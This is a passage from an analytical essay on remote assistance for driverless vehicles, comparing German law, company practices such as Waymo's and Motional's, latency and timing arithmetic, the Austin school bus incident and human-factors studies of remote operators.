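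If the supervisor does not approve the manoeuvre, the vehicle stays where it is, in its minimal risk condition. This is a sensible default when it is stopped behind a lorry on a quiet street, but it is more awkward on a narrow road with a tram waiting behind, where the supervisor will feel some pressure to approve.

In Germany, a driverless vehicle therefore needs human approval only for exceptions. It does not need approval for an ordinary unprotected left turn, because the turn is legal and the vehicle can complete it within its normal rules. The same is usually true of a lane change in dense traffic. The vehicle is more likely to need approval in a construction zone, for example when cones lead it across a line that it may not normally cross.

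The ministry explains that Germany also created the supervisor's role to comply with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, particularly on deactivating the vehicle, and with a 2018 UN resolution. The law is therefore weak evidence that a person makes these manoeuvres safer, because its drafters needed to involve a human whether or not approval reduced errors.

Still, the German law could produce the evidence that is missing elsewhere. The vehicle's keeper has to store the number and times of authorised alternative manoeuvres, along with the connection's latency and bandwidth. The authorities are allowed to collect these records to monitor whether the vehicles operate safely. They could also use them to compare how often supervisors authorise manoeuvres with how often crashes and near misses occur. In the United States, only the companies can make this comparison.

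Practical experience was limited in the law's first years. In June 2024, the ministry's list of current approvals included 91 systems approved for trials, ten of them at roughly Level 4, but no vehicles with the full operating permit that the 2021 law introduced.

### Approval from a standstill

No American federal rule requires an arrangement like Germany's, but some companies have set one up. According to May Mobility's letter to Senator Markey, its remote agents approve a choice the vehicle proposes when that choice may take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". In effect, engineers have approved most manoeuvres before the trip, and an agent considers the exceptions one at a time.

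The letter does not list the pre-approved behaviour, so an outsider cannot tell whether it includes an unprotected turn behind a parked van. Two companies could describe their procedure in the same words even if one has a long list and rarely asks for human approval, while the other has a short list and asks constantly.

When May Mobility's vehicle proposes such a choice, it sends the request to an agent in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Latency is generally 100 to 140 milliseconds, far less than the time a person needs to understand the scene. The ADS checks the agent's answer against current conditions before acting.

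May Mobility's software also blocks expired commands. The company describes this as a security measure, but it should also help prevent a vehicle from acting on an agent's approval that arrives late, when the street may have changed.

The company records each agent's suggestions in the vehicle's log and reviews them. When reviewers find a request that an agent could have handled better, they turn it into a simulation for training. This is a useful way to reduce ph, though the company does not publish the results.

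Motional's vehicle comes to a safe stop before it sends a request to the agent, as in the company's example of unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point. After the agent approves the proposed plan or suggests another, the ADS checks the road again and proceeds only if it can do so safely. If the connection fails during the request, the vehicle moves to a safe position or stays in one.

Most of Motional's requests come from vehicles that are stationary or moving very slowly, so asking has little downside and the agent does not have to answer before a gap closes. This also limits which manoeuvres the procedure suits. A vehicle can stop at a blocked pick-up area or before a confusing construction zone, but it cannot sensibly stop on a busy motorway to ask whether to change lanes. At an unprotected turn, it can wait behind the line for approval, but the agent can then only approve turning in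 general, and the vehicle still has to choose the gap.

Motional can also use plans that agents have reviewed as training data, so that its vehicles later handle similar scenes without approval. In 2022, about 90% of the company's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share fell to about 6% after the company improved how its vehicles change lanes and otherwise avoid obstacles.

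These are shares of all requests, so they do not show whether the total fell. But the change is large enough to suggest that vehicles now handle many of these obstacles without help. For those obstacles, "allowed on approval" was a step towards "allowed". However, the approvals serve as training data, so an agent who regularly accepts poor plans would teach the vehicle to repeat them.

Motional reports no crash or near miss that remote assistance caused or contributed to. This is somewhat reassuring, but hard to weigh without knowing the number of requests for assistance.

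### Extending the operating limits during a trip

A person who approves an unusual plan gives the vehicle one-time permission to do something it may not normally do. In *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (2025), Le Large, Brecht and colleagues, engineers from two German universities, propose a way to build this approval into an existing ADS. They describe it as extending the operational design domain (ODD) while the vehicle is on the road.

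The remote operator does not steer or draw a path. Instead, the operator changes the limits within which the vehicle's planner has to find one. The planner looks for the path that makes the most progress along a reference line without straying far from it, subject to two kinds of limit. The first keeps the vehicle between a left and a right boundary:

E_right + R ≤ e ≤ E_left − R

Here e is how far the vehicle's centre is from the reference line, with left as positive. E_left and E_right are the boundaries, and R is the radius of a circle that represents the vehicle's body. With a lane 3.5 m wide and R set at 1 m, the boundaries are 1.75 m away on each side and the centre can move 0.75 m either way. If the operator opens the neighbouring lane by moving the left boundary to 5.25 m, the centre can move up to 4.25 m to the left, which is enough to pass a blockage in the original lane.

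The second limit is a stopping point that the vehicle may not pass. When an obstacle blocks the lane, this point is just before the obstacle, so the planner can only wait.

The software that chooses between behaviours, such as following the lane, also requests help. In this software, called an arbitration graph, each behaviour signals whether it can be used in the current situation, and a higher level picks one. Le Large and colleagues added remote help as a behaviour with the highest priority and left the others unchanged. Remote help becomes available when the vehicle has stood still for a set time. Once it is active, the vehicle cannot return to normal automated driving until the operator agrees.

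They tested this in simulation on a map of their test track in Karlsruhe. In the first scenario, the vehicle mistakes smoke from a manhole cover for an obstacle:

1. At 6 seconds, the vehicle stops in front of the smoke.
2. At 31 seconds, after standing still for 25 seconds, it requests help.
3. At 57 seconds, the operator, who has decided that the smoke is harmless, moves the stopping point beyond it. The vehicle plans a path and sends it for approval.
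4. At 61 seconds, the operator approves the path and the vehicle sets off.
5. At 78 seconds, the operator hands control back to the ADS.

The vehicle stood still for 55 seconds. It took 25 seconds to establish that it was stuck, and the operator took another 30 to understand the scene, change the limit and approve the path. Le Large and colleagues suggest that the waiting time could depend on the situation, with a longer wait near a traffic light or in a jam. These timings come from a demonstration, so they do not show how quickly trained staff would work with a full queue of requests.

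In the second scenario, a concrete barrier has fallen off a lorry, and the vehicle cannot pass it without breaking traffic rules. The operator marks out a larger area in which the vehicle may drive, then approves the path it plans. German law provides for a technical supervisor in such cases, but the research design also requires the operator to watch the whole manoeuvre and be ready to stop it, because the vehicle is outside its usual ODD.

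This takes more of the operator's time than a quick approval. In the smoke example, the operator is busy for 47 seconds, from the request to the handover. Le Large and colleagues cite a figure that Cruise staff intervened every 2.5 miles. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, that is one request every ten minutes per vehicle. An operator who spent 47 seconds on each request could serve at most 12 vehicles, and considerably fewer if no vehicle were to wait in a queue.

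The smoke example also shows a disagreement about whether an operator should be able to overrule the vehicle's object detection. Under Motional's rule, a detected object overrides the agent's approval, so the vehicle would stay behind the smoke for as long as it mistook the smoke for an obstacle. Le Large and colleagues let the operator send the vehicle through the supposed obstacle. This gets the vehicle moving, but an operator who mistakes a real object for smoke could cause a collision. A reasonable compromise might be to let the operator dismiss one object while the vehicle keeps braking for everything else.

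Whether approval extends the ODD is also debatable. In a few seconds, an operator can change a boundary in the planner but cannot redesign or retest the vehicle. If the manufacturer has already tested the vehicle on paths like the one round the barrier, the operator is supplying a missing condition, much as a working data connection does. If not, the operator is judging an untested manoeuvre safe from a video feed and a map of what the vehicle has detected.

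## Third view: the vehicle decides and the human advises

On the third view, a remote agent looking at an ambiguous row of cones reports which lane looks closed, and the ADS decides what to do with that information. The agent does not have to judge whether a manoeuvre is safe. If the agent doesn't answer, the ADS keeps driving using the information it already has or finds somewhere to stop. Unprotected turns and dense lane changes count as ordinary driving, so the vehicle can begin one without human approval.

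Three of the companies that wrote to Senator Markey describe this arrangement similarly. Waymo wrote that an agent provides data or advice, "which the ADS then decides whether to use or reject". Zoox, another robotaxi company, wrote that its ADS "will determine whether and how to appropriately and safely execute any guidance". Interiano describes the same rule for Aurora's trucks.

On this view, a person may understand an odd scene better than the software, but always sees it slightly late. The vehicle has current data, including on a cyclist coming up beside it. The person therefore advises on questions that can wait, such as which lane is closed, while the vehicle makes the urgent decisions. Safety also depends less on the connection. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if a specialist never responds, for example by pulling off the freeway, and Zoox's robotaxis can pull over without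 a connection.

The best evidence for this view is Waymo's safety record. The company told Markey that its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas over their first 127 million driverless miles. This is a strong result, but it covers the whole service, including its remote staff. Ambiguous construction zones also make up a small part of those miles, so the cars could handle them badly without much effect on the average.

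### One request, from trigger to execution

Waymo's *Fleet response*, a 2024 description of its remote assistance, gives the example of a car approaching a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones. The ADS may send an agent a question about which lane the cones are meant to close. According to the company's letter, the ADS sends such requests when more context might help, even if it could confidently proceed without that context.

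Waymo's software assigns the request to an available agent certified for that type of question. The agent can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, rewind it, and look at a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected. Zoox also shows its agents the ADS's next planned action.

The agent can then influence the car's path in several ways. The mildest is to mark a lane as closed and leave the ADS to determine how to respond. The agent can also request a particular lane or, in the most complex situations, propose a path for the ADS to evaluate.

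On average, a Waymo car gets its answer within "a matter of seconds", including transmission and the agent's thinking time, and it keeps driving while it waits. A car that detects the cones from 100 m away at 30 mph takes about seven and a half seconds to reach them, and its view improves as it approaches. This helps explain why, according to Waymo, the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers.

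Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive. That is fair, since many requests turn out to be unnecessary. But Markey also asked what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan, which would be a much better measure, and Waymo withheld that too.

When an answer arrives, the ADS checks it against the current surroundings. In one case Waymo describes, an agent proposed a path, but the car delayed taking it because a cyclist was about to get in the way. After the road cleared, the car backed up to make space, the agent proposed merging back onto the road, and the car did so.

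In *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, Andrew Miller (2026) defends this arrangement with a similar cone example. If an agent reports that the left lane is open but the ADS detects something in it, the ADS can request clarification or stay where it is. Miller compares this to a taxi driver who radios the dispatcher about a confusing situation. He thinks the alternatives, a vehicle that freezes or one that goes ahead with too much confidence, are worse.

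### The industry's rules and Waymo's audit

The 2023 best practice from AVSC, the industry consortium, describes the same process in general terms. It covers the data a vehicle should collect for the remote assistant, the triggers for a request, and the possible responses. It also suggests training and distinguishes remote assistance from jobs such as fleet monitoring, dispatching and customer support, even when one person does several of them.

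Under this best practice, remote assistants have no safety-critical role. As AutoVision News explains, nobody expects them to notice a danger and intervene, and their main purpose is to keep trips going without sending someone out to the vehicle. Frequent requests then raise the company's costs but do not reduce safety.

Koopman disputes this in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*. He points out that identifying an object or reading a traffic signal is part of driving, and that a mistake in either can cause a crash. An assistant can therefore affect safety without watching the vehicle continuously or touching its controls.

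AVSC's definition of a trigger also differs from Waymo's practice. In the best practice, a trigger is a situation the ADS is not designed to handle, though the ADS should still be able to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. Waymo's cars also send requests in situations they could handle alone. "Remote assistance" therefore includes both second opinions and help with situations the ADS is not designed to handle.

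In 2025, TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme against the best practice. Waymo (2025) reports that the auditors reviewed the training and how staff put it into practice, and spent several days observing operations on site. According to the company's letter, they also examined cybersecurity and checked that agents were giving assistance rather than driving remotely. They confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed the best practice. (A separate audit covered how Waymo manages its safety case, the formal argument that its cars are safe enough for public roads.)

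The audit is good evidence that Waymo has a real training programme and that its agents do not steer the cars. It is weaker evidence that the agents answer well, because Waymo's accounts of the audit include no error rate for agents and no figure for how often cars reject bad advice. An agent gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus roughly two months after Waymo announced the results.

AVSC has since published a second document, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), on how companies should train, qualify and assess remote assistants. It may give future auditors more to check on this point.

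### Does the list of hard manoeuvres shrink?

Supporters of this view expect vehicles to need less advice as engineers train the software on past requests. If they are right, a rule that requires approval for a fixed list of manoeuvres will soon have people approving manoeuvres the vehicle already does well.

The most specific support for this argument comes from Motional's letter, which reports that obstacle requests fell from about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. These figures are shares, so they don't show how the total number of interactions changed. The table starts from an assumed 100 requests in 2022 over some fixed distance.

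| Assumption | Obstacle requests | Other requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 2022 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other requests stayed the same | 0.6 | 10 | 10.6 |
| The total stayed the same | 6 | 94 | 100 |
| Obstacle requests stayed the same | 90 | 1,410 | 1,500 |

In the second row, the vehicles need almost 90% less help. In the third, they need as much help as before, but for different reasons. The last row is hard to believe because it would require other requests to rise 141-fold, so Motional's vehicles have almost certainly become better at passing obstacles.

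The mix could also have changed because Motional changed where or how its vehicles operate. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey notes that the vehicles typically run with a human supervisor on board, who may resolve some problems without a remote request. Stationary obstacles are most relevant to lane changes and construction zones, so Motional's figures provide no evidence that its vehicles have improved at turning across traffic.

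The number of requests per mile would be more useful. Waymo told Markey that its rate had fallen "materially" but gave no numbers. Even if the rate falls, total requests can rise as the fleet grows. If the rate halves while the mileage triples, agents receive 50% more requests.

The number of requests may also fall because vehicles fail to request help when they should. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman warns that measuring how often vehicles request help undermines safety if it pressures a company to reduce that number.

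The list can also grow again. Waymo returned to freeways after the construction-zone recall, but California barred it from them in November. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that the ban followed further construction-zone encounters on Highway 101. More driving revealed a weakness that Waymo evidently thought it had fixed.

Miller himself describes the range of possible driving situations as effectively infinite. If so, vehicles will always send some requests to human agents. Those requests will tend to involve unusual situations, because software learns the common ones first. Agents may therefore make more mistakes per request as the vehicles improve, even if they make fewer in total.

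### Tesla's wider remote powers

Tesla gives its remote staff more power. According to its letter, they may change the car's path, move it a short distance forwards or backwards, change its destination, restart its systems or, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph.

Before a remote operator can drive, Tesla's system checks the connection quality and the car's condition. It also limits speed and acceleration. Tesla justifies remote driving by saying that an operator can quickly move a car stopped in a bad place, without waiting for a first responder or employee to arrive. This is an advantage over a service that has to leave the car there until someone reaches it.

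Remote driving removes much of the protection this view relies on, because the ADS no longer chooses the manoeuvre. Electrek (2026) describes three crashes in which a Tesla got stuck and a remote operator took over. In one, the operator turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In another, in January 2026, the operator hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports at least two such crashes in Austin, both with a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers.

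Crash reports include only the remote interventions that ended in a collision, so Electrek's remark that every reported intervention did so doesn't show how often remote driving leads to a crash. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate that rate without knowing how often operators drive. Still, a fence and a barricade are large, stationary objects, so an ADS checking the operator's choices should have had a good chance of stopping for them.

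### When advice works as approval

Critics object that if a vehicle waits for an answer before it moves, the agent is approving the manoeuvre, whatever the company calls it. The clearest evidence comes from Waymo's filing to California's utilities regulator about the San Francisco power cut. Waymo (2026) explained that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation that it is safe to proceed, and then "wait until their requests are addressed".

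Waymo wrote to Markey 18 days later that the ADS continues to make its own decisions while a request is pending. Both statements can be true, since waiting is also a decision. But at such a junction, waiting is the only decision the car can make without human approval.

Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, develops the objection through a thought experiment about a trolley that steers itself along a fixed route. A person on board works the accelerator and brake, and is plainly the driver. Koopman then changes one thing at a time:

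1. The person moves to a remote centre and works the same pedals while watching a video feed.
2. Two buttons, "stop" and "go", replace the pedals.
3. The trolley begins to obey traffic lights by itself, while the person watches and corrects its mistakes.
4. When unsure, the trolley stops and displays the question "Is this light green or red?" The person answers with the same buttons.
5. The person stops watching and connects only when the question appears.
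6. The answer becomes one input to a machine-learning system, which almost always moves the trolley after "go".
7. The company renames the person a "remote assistant" and makes no technical change.

Koopman finds no obvious step at which the person stops being responsible for entering the junction on red. The third step seems more debatable than he suggests, because from then on the trolley makes most of the decisions. But he is right about the last step, because a new job title does not change who caused the trolley to move.

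Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a similar mistake on a real road. In January 2024, a Waymo car drove through a red light after a remote operator gave it a wrong command. A moped rider with a green light fell, apparently while reacting to the car. No injuries were reported.

Koopman rejects companies' possible defense that the vehicle asked only as a precaution. He argues that the person shares responsibility for the result if their answer changes what the vehicle does, and that asking was a waste of time if it doesn't. He also argues that a system sure enough to act would not need to ask.

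That last step does not follow, as the two rows of cones show. Suppose the vehicle should drive through the gap only if it estimates at least a 99% chance that the gap is the route, and that agents answer correctly 95% of the time. If the agent's mistakes are unrelated to the vehicle's, a yes multiplies the odds that the gap is the route by 19 (0.95 / 0.05), and a no divides them by 19. The percentages in brackets are the vehicle's estimates after each answer.

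| Vehicle's own certainty | No answer | After a yes | After a no | Effect of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Waits | Waits (98%) | Waits (11%) | Not enough by itself |
| 90% | Waits | Goes (99.4%) | Waits (32%) | Approval |
| 99.5% | Goes | Goes (99.97%) | Waits (91%) | Veto |
| 99.99% | Goes | Goes (over 99.99%) | Goes (99.8%) | None |

At 90%, the agent's answer decides whether the vehicle moves, so Koopman's objection succeeds. At 99.5%, the vehicle would go without an answer, but asking is still useful because a no would make it wait. A vehicle can also move from one row to another as it gets closer. It might send a request at 90%, get a better view and reach 99.5% before anyone replies, which would fit Waymo's statement that most requests resolve themselves.

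So the same question can be a request for approval or for a second opinion, depending on what the vehicle would do without an answer. Waymo argues in a footnote to its California filing that, without expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain the vehicle needed remote help to proceed. That is reasonable for a single stop, but Waymo has the logs and could replay a sample of requests without the agents' answers to estimate how often the answers mattered.

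The companies' other reply is that the ADS checks every answer. All seven assured Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. This protection works well when the vehicle can detect the danger itself, as with the cyclist in the proposed path, but much less well when the agent is wrong about something the vehicle could not determine, such as whether a light is red or a bus is loading children.

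International regulators have also had trouble separating these roles. According to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a UN working group had recorded that its members could not agree on how to define "remote intervention" and "remote interaction". A proposed replacement text treats the two terms as equivalent. Both would cover cases where the ADS "requires support" with tactical decisions but continues to do all the driving. That wording leaves open who is responsible for a mistake.

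Koopman would prefer to hold the manufacturer accountable for negligent driving whenever the ADS is engaged, including when it accepts bad advice. He recommends against blaming the remote assistant, who may have little time and a poor view. This is closer to the companies' position than the argument over job titles suggests, since they already insist that the ADS is responsible for the driving. But an ADS cannot pay compensation, so the manufacturer would have to accept that responsibility.

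## Does human approval improve the decision, and does it arrive in time?

A remote human can make a manoeuvre safer only if their answer is better than the vehicle's and arrives before the situation changes. Timing is easier to check than the quality of the answer because it mostly requires arithmetic.

### Five seconds at a junction

Suppose the delivery van in the opening scene has driven off, so the car can see the oncoming traffic. The car needs a six-second gap to cross the two lanes, and the traffic is moving at 45 mph, or 20.1 metres a second. The car detects a six-second gap, with the next vehicle 121 m away, and asks a remote agent for approval. If approval takes five seconds to arrive, the oncoming vehicle will have travelled about 100 m and will be 20 m, or one second, from the junction.

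If a human takes five seconds to answer, the car needs an eleven-second gap to have six seconds left, so it would have to ask while the next vehicle is still 221 m away. Its sensors may not reach that far, and gaps this long are uncommon in busy traffic. If oncoming vehicles arrive at random, one every five seconds on average across the two lanes, 30% of gaps last at least six seconds but only 11% last at least eleven. Waiting for approval would therefore make the car miss almost two-thirds of the gaps it could otherwise use.

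On a 25 mph street, traffic covers only 123 m in eleven seconds, so the car could detect a long enough gap in time to ask a human about it. But almost any planner would accept a gap with five seconds to spare without human approval.

A person can approve the turn in general and let the vehicle choose the gap. This works when the approval depends on facts that stay true for longer than the answer takes, such as whether the traffic signal has failed or the van opposite has parked, but not when it depends on whether a pedestrian is about to step into the crosswalk, which can change before the answer arrives.

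Dense lane changes have the same problem as turns. A helpful driver who slows by 10 km/h can open the extra space needed in two and a half seconds, but may lose patience before an answer that takes five seconds arrives. At a construction zone, a vehicle doing 30 mph covers 67 m in five seconds, so it may have to start braking before it gets a reply. But it can stop and wait, since the construction zone will still be there when the reply arrives.

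### Latency and response time

Latency is the time a message takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote human agent. Response time also includes the wait for a free agent and the time the agent needs to understand the scene and decide. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked the seven companies for their average and worst-case latency. The last column of the table shows how far traffic at 45 mph travels while a message goes to the agent and back. It assumes equal latency in both directions unless the company gave separate figures.

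| Company | Reported one-way latency | Distance travelled during a round trip |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | 4–6 m, 20 m at worst |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | 6 m |
| Waymo, agents overseas | 250 ms | 10 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 8 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | 8 m |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | 13 m |
| Aurora, Tesla | No figures given | – |

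The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats the spread in these figures as a safety risk because each company has in effect set its own limit. It cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. That is plausible, because a remote driver needs the latest image for every steering correction. Approving a maneuver is different, and the office acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

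In the turn example, Waymo's overseas connection accounts for only 10 m of the 100 m lost to a five-second answer. Halving its latency would save 5 m, while an agent who decided one second sooner would save 20 m. Latency matters more at Tesla, whose remote operators may drive a car at up to 10 mph. At that speed, the car moves 1.3 m in 300 ms, which is enough to hit a fence that looked a safe distance away on the operator's screen.

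The companies have disclosed much less about response time. Waymo describes its average as "a matter of seconds", which could mean three seconds or fifteen. In the smoke demonstration by Le Large and colleagues, the operator took 30 seconds to understand the scene, change the limit and approve a path.

Markey's staff conclude that several companies' vehicles depend on timely human advice, because the vehicles pull over if they cannot reach an agent in time. The vehicles do depend on it to finish the trip, but less so to stay safe. The staff make a stronger point when they note that a vehicle may need advice even to reach a safe place.

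### Clearing a left turn from a desk

*The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness* (Schrank, Kaas and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation test of how well people choose the gap themselves. A driverless shuttle stopped at a junction with two lanes in each direction and a failed traffic signal, then requested clearance to turn left. The 37 participants, all regular drivers, watched the oncoming traffic on a wide monitor and pressed a button when they saw a suitable gap. Cars approached at 40 km/h in groups of 5 to 12 per lane, separated by gaps of three different lengths. Cyclists and pedestrians also crossed the shuttle's path.

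Each participant cleared 24 turns, for a total of 888. The researchers varied the camera view (from the driver's position, from behind and above, or from overhead) and added fog to half the turns. In half of them, the display also drew boxes around the relevant road users to represent data from the vehicle's sensors.

The fog reduced visibility to 25 m, which an oncoming car covered in 2.25 seconds. In clear conditions, the driver's view showed cars from 116 m away, more than ten seconds before they arrived. Participants had significantly more collisions in fog and turned with less distance to the oncoming vehicles. They could see far too little to judge a gap, yet they took about as long to decide as in clear weather. Their task was to find a gap, so a real agent who could refuse the turn might do better.

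With the boxes on, participants performed about as well in fog as in clear weather, replicating an earlier experiment by the same group. The result is useful for designing an agent's display, but it is less helpful to the argument for human approval because the improvement came from the vehicle's sensors. A vehicle that can detect an oncoming car through fog already has that car's position and can measure its speed, so it is unclear what a person adds by choosing a gap from a picture of the same data.

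Participants also took longer to decide with the boxes. Schrank and colleagues see this as a trade-off, in which quicker decisions lead to more collisions, and advise against giving remote staff time-critical tasks or time limits. The evidence for the trade-off is partly indirect, because the boxes also revealed road users whom participants might have missed, and that alone could explain the drop in collisions. Participants also decided faster with the overhead view than with the view from behind, but collisions did not differ significantly. The advice is still consistent with the calculation for a five-second answer.

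Participants may have been reckless because nobody could get hurt in the simulation, and none of them worked as a remote operator. The experiment also had no automated vehicle choosing gaps by itself for comparison, so it cannot show whether a person reduces the error rate, which the rule for when to ask for approval depends on.

### The school bus in Austin

The Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin had already stopped when it requested human help with something a person should be able to see at a glance. It did not need anyone to choose a gap in traffic.

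At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, the bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street, which has two through lanes in each direction and no median. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, the morning was clear and the road was dry. The NTSB describes what happened after the Waymo car, heading the other way, had stopped:

1. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it, travelling in the same direction.
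2. The Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. Another car passed the bus, using the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
4. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

Nobody has yet explained the agent's mistake. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether a slow connection gave the agent an outdated picture. This seems unlikely, because the bus had apparently been showing its signals since before the Waymo car stopped. Even a picture several seconds old should have shown them.

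Markey's staff also ask whether the agent held a US driving licence. Waymo's overseas agents, who make up half of its remote assistance workforce, need only a local licence, and Markey's staff reasonably worry that these agents may not know US traffic rules. But this agent was in Michigan, so the case provides no evidence about the overseas agents. The other drivers may have influenced the decision, since an agent watching live video could have seen a car pass the bus without stopping.

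The wording of the question may also have contributed. It combines two questions, whether this is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and a "no" to either produces the same reply. "No" is also the answer that lets the car go. An agent who overlooks the flashing lights, or cannot see them clearly, will tend to reply "no", and the car will then proceed as if the agent had confirmed that the way was clear.

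Waymo could reverse the question and ask whether the bus has its lights off and its stop arms folded. The agent would then have to see both before giving the answer that lets the car proceed. An option to reply "can't tell" would also help, if agents don't already have one.

The car could also have rejected the answer. In the cone example, the vehicle must be 99% sure and agents are right 95% of the time. With those figures, a "no" would lower a 50% chance of active signals to 5%, which is still far too high to drive past children. The car should proceed on a "no" only if it had already estimated that chance at below about 16%.

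Waymo has not published the car's estimate. The car may have been fairly confident that the signals were off, or Waymo may have had good reason to rate its agents above 95%. If neither is true, the software gave the agent's reply too much weight.

The companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice offers little protection when, as here, the advice concerns what the vehicle is uncertain about. A sensible precaution would be to require a second agent's agreement before a car that has stopped for a possible school bus is released. The car is already stationary, so waiting a few more seconds would do little harm.

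### Would the car have done better alone?

Waymo's software had also made this mistake by itself, as the company explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo programs its cars to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, some cars that were stopping or had already stopped for a school bus calculated that they might be in its way and drove on.

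The first known case was on 22 September, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had folded. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last on 14 November. By 17 November it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of the way. The fault caused no collisions.

The update was therefore in place eight weeks before the agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer. It did not end the problem elsewhere either. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported on 9 November that the regulator was examining whether the update had worked, in a query covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one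 in which a car stopped briefly, then continued while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta had recorded six more.

It is hard to tell from these incidents whether asking a person helped. If the cars would otherwise have driven past many of these buses, an agent who is right 95% of the time would prevent most violations, and the Austin error would be one of the exceptions. But if the updated cars would nearly always have stayed put, asking an agent added a new source of error. The NTSB has described an agent's reply in only one case, although it is also investigating others in Austin, including one two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route.

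The investigators have not yet announced a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. The most useful figures it could contain are how many of the cars requested help and how often the agents answered correctly.

Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop operating at pick-up and drop-off times, a solution that did not depend on either the car or the agent. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the vehicle safety regulator to Waymo, mentions the request. Koopman says Waymo refused, and suggests that it could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used online bus tracking to keep the cars away from buses. Stopping during those hours would have left some passengers without a ride, but it would have prevented the January error.

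### Following the vehicle's lead

A person's approval adds little if the person usually accepts the vehicle's assessment. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) studied how 24 people decided whether a vehicle needed help. Each participant monitored three, five, seven and nine vehicles in separate 15-minute sessions. The vehicles sometimes stopped, and participants had to identify the stuck ones and assign them to another operator. The screen showed video from each vehicle, a timer, a coloured border and a short message, such as "Stopped At Traffic Lights".

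The vehicle's message had the greatest influence on whether participants helped. When the vehicle asked for help, participants provided it 92% of the time, so about one request in twelve got no help. When it did not ask, they left it alone 94% of the time. These figures measure agreement with the message, not accuracy. Participants may have deferred to the vehicle, or they may have looked at the video and agreed with the message because the vehicle's messages were usually a good guide.

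Participants were more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still, whether or not it needed help. The correlation between stopping time and intervention was 0.83, where 1 is a perfect correlation. More than half of the unnecessary interventions involved vehicles picking up or dropping off passengers, stops that took 45 seconds on average.

The border normally turned amber after a vehicle had been stationary for ten seconds. When Bogg and Birrell sometimes withheld this signal, participants intervened more, whether or not the vehicle was stuck. Participants seem to have taken the amber border as a sign that the vehicle had detected the delay and was handling it.

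Both results are relevant to approving a manoeuvre, although that is a different task from noticing a stuck vehicle. An agent who approves a path through cones is judging a plan that the vehicle has already presented as reasonable. A minute's wait, with a passenger on board and traffic behind, puts the agent under more pressure to approve it. A company could measure how well agents resist these influences by occasionally inserting a bad plan into training sessions and counting how many agents refuse it.

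Drivers who confirm manoeuvres from the driving seat face no latency or queue, but they may accept whatever the car suggests. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025) modelled how people respond to an automated vehicle's suggestions, using 54 participants in a desktop simulator. Before the drive, a voice told them how accurate the system was, and they responded to its suggestions with keyboard keys instead of a steering wheel and pedals. Drivers on the road rarely have such a figure, so they have to learn from experience how far to trust the car, and after many uneventful lane changes they may start to confirm without looking.

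### Several requests at once

Remote agents become slower when several vehicles need them at the same time. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, had 23 people guide up to four simulated vehicles at once through roadworks on a fast road. The participants had two minutes to deal with all the requests, which arrived together. They used three methods:

- In path planning, the vehicle offered up to three paths and the participant chose one.
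- In waypoint guidance, the participant clicked a series of points for the vehicle to follow.
- In trajectory guidance, the participant drew the whole path with the mouse.

Choosing from paths the vehicle proposes is the closest of these methods to manoeuvre approval, and it worked best. Participants left vehicles waiting for less time and kept them closer to the middle of the lane. They also rated its usability at 82 out of 100, compared with 65 for clicking points and 58 for drawing. Drawing resolved the fewest requests and became much harder as requests increased.

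With every method, participants missed more requests and waits grew longer as the number of requests rose. Participants rated their workload at 5.5 on a 20-point scale with one vehicle and 9.5 with four. Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three requests at a time may be suitable. They also conclude that participants were most satisfied with two, but they appear to have misread their results, because lower scores on their satisfaction scale are better and two requests scored worse than one.

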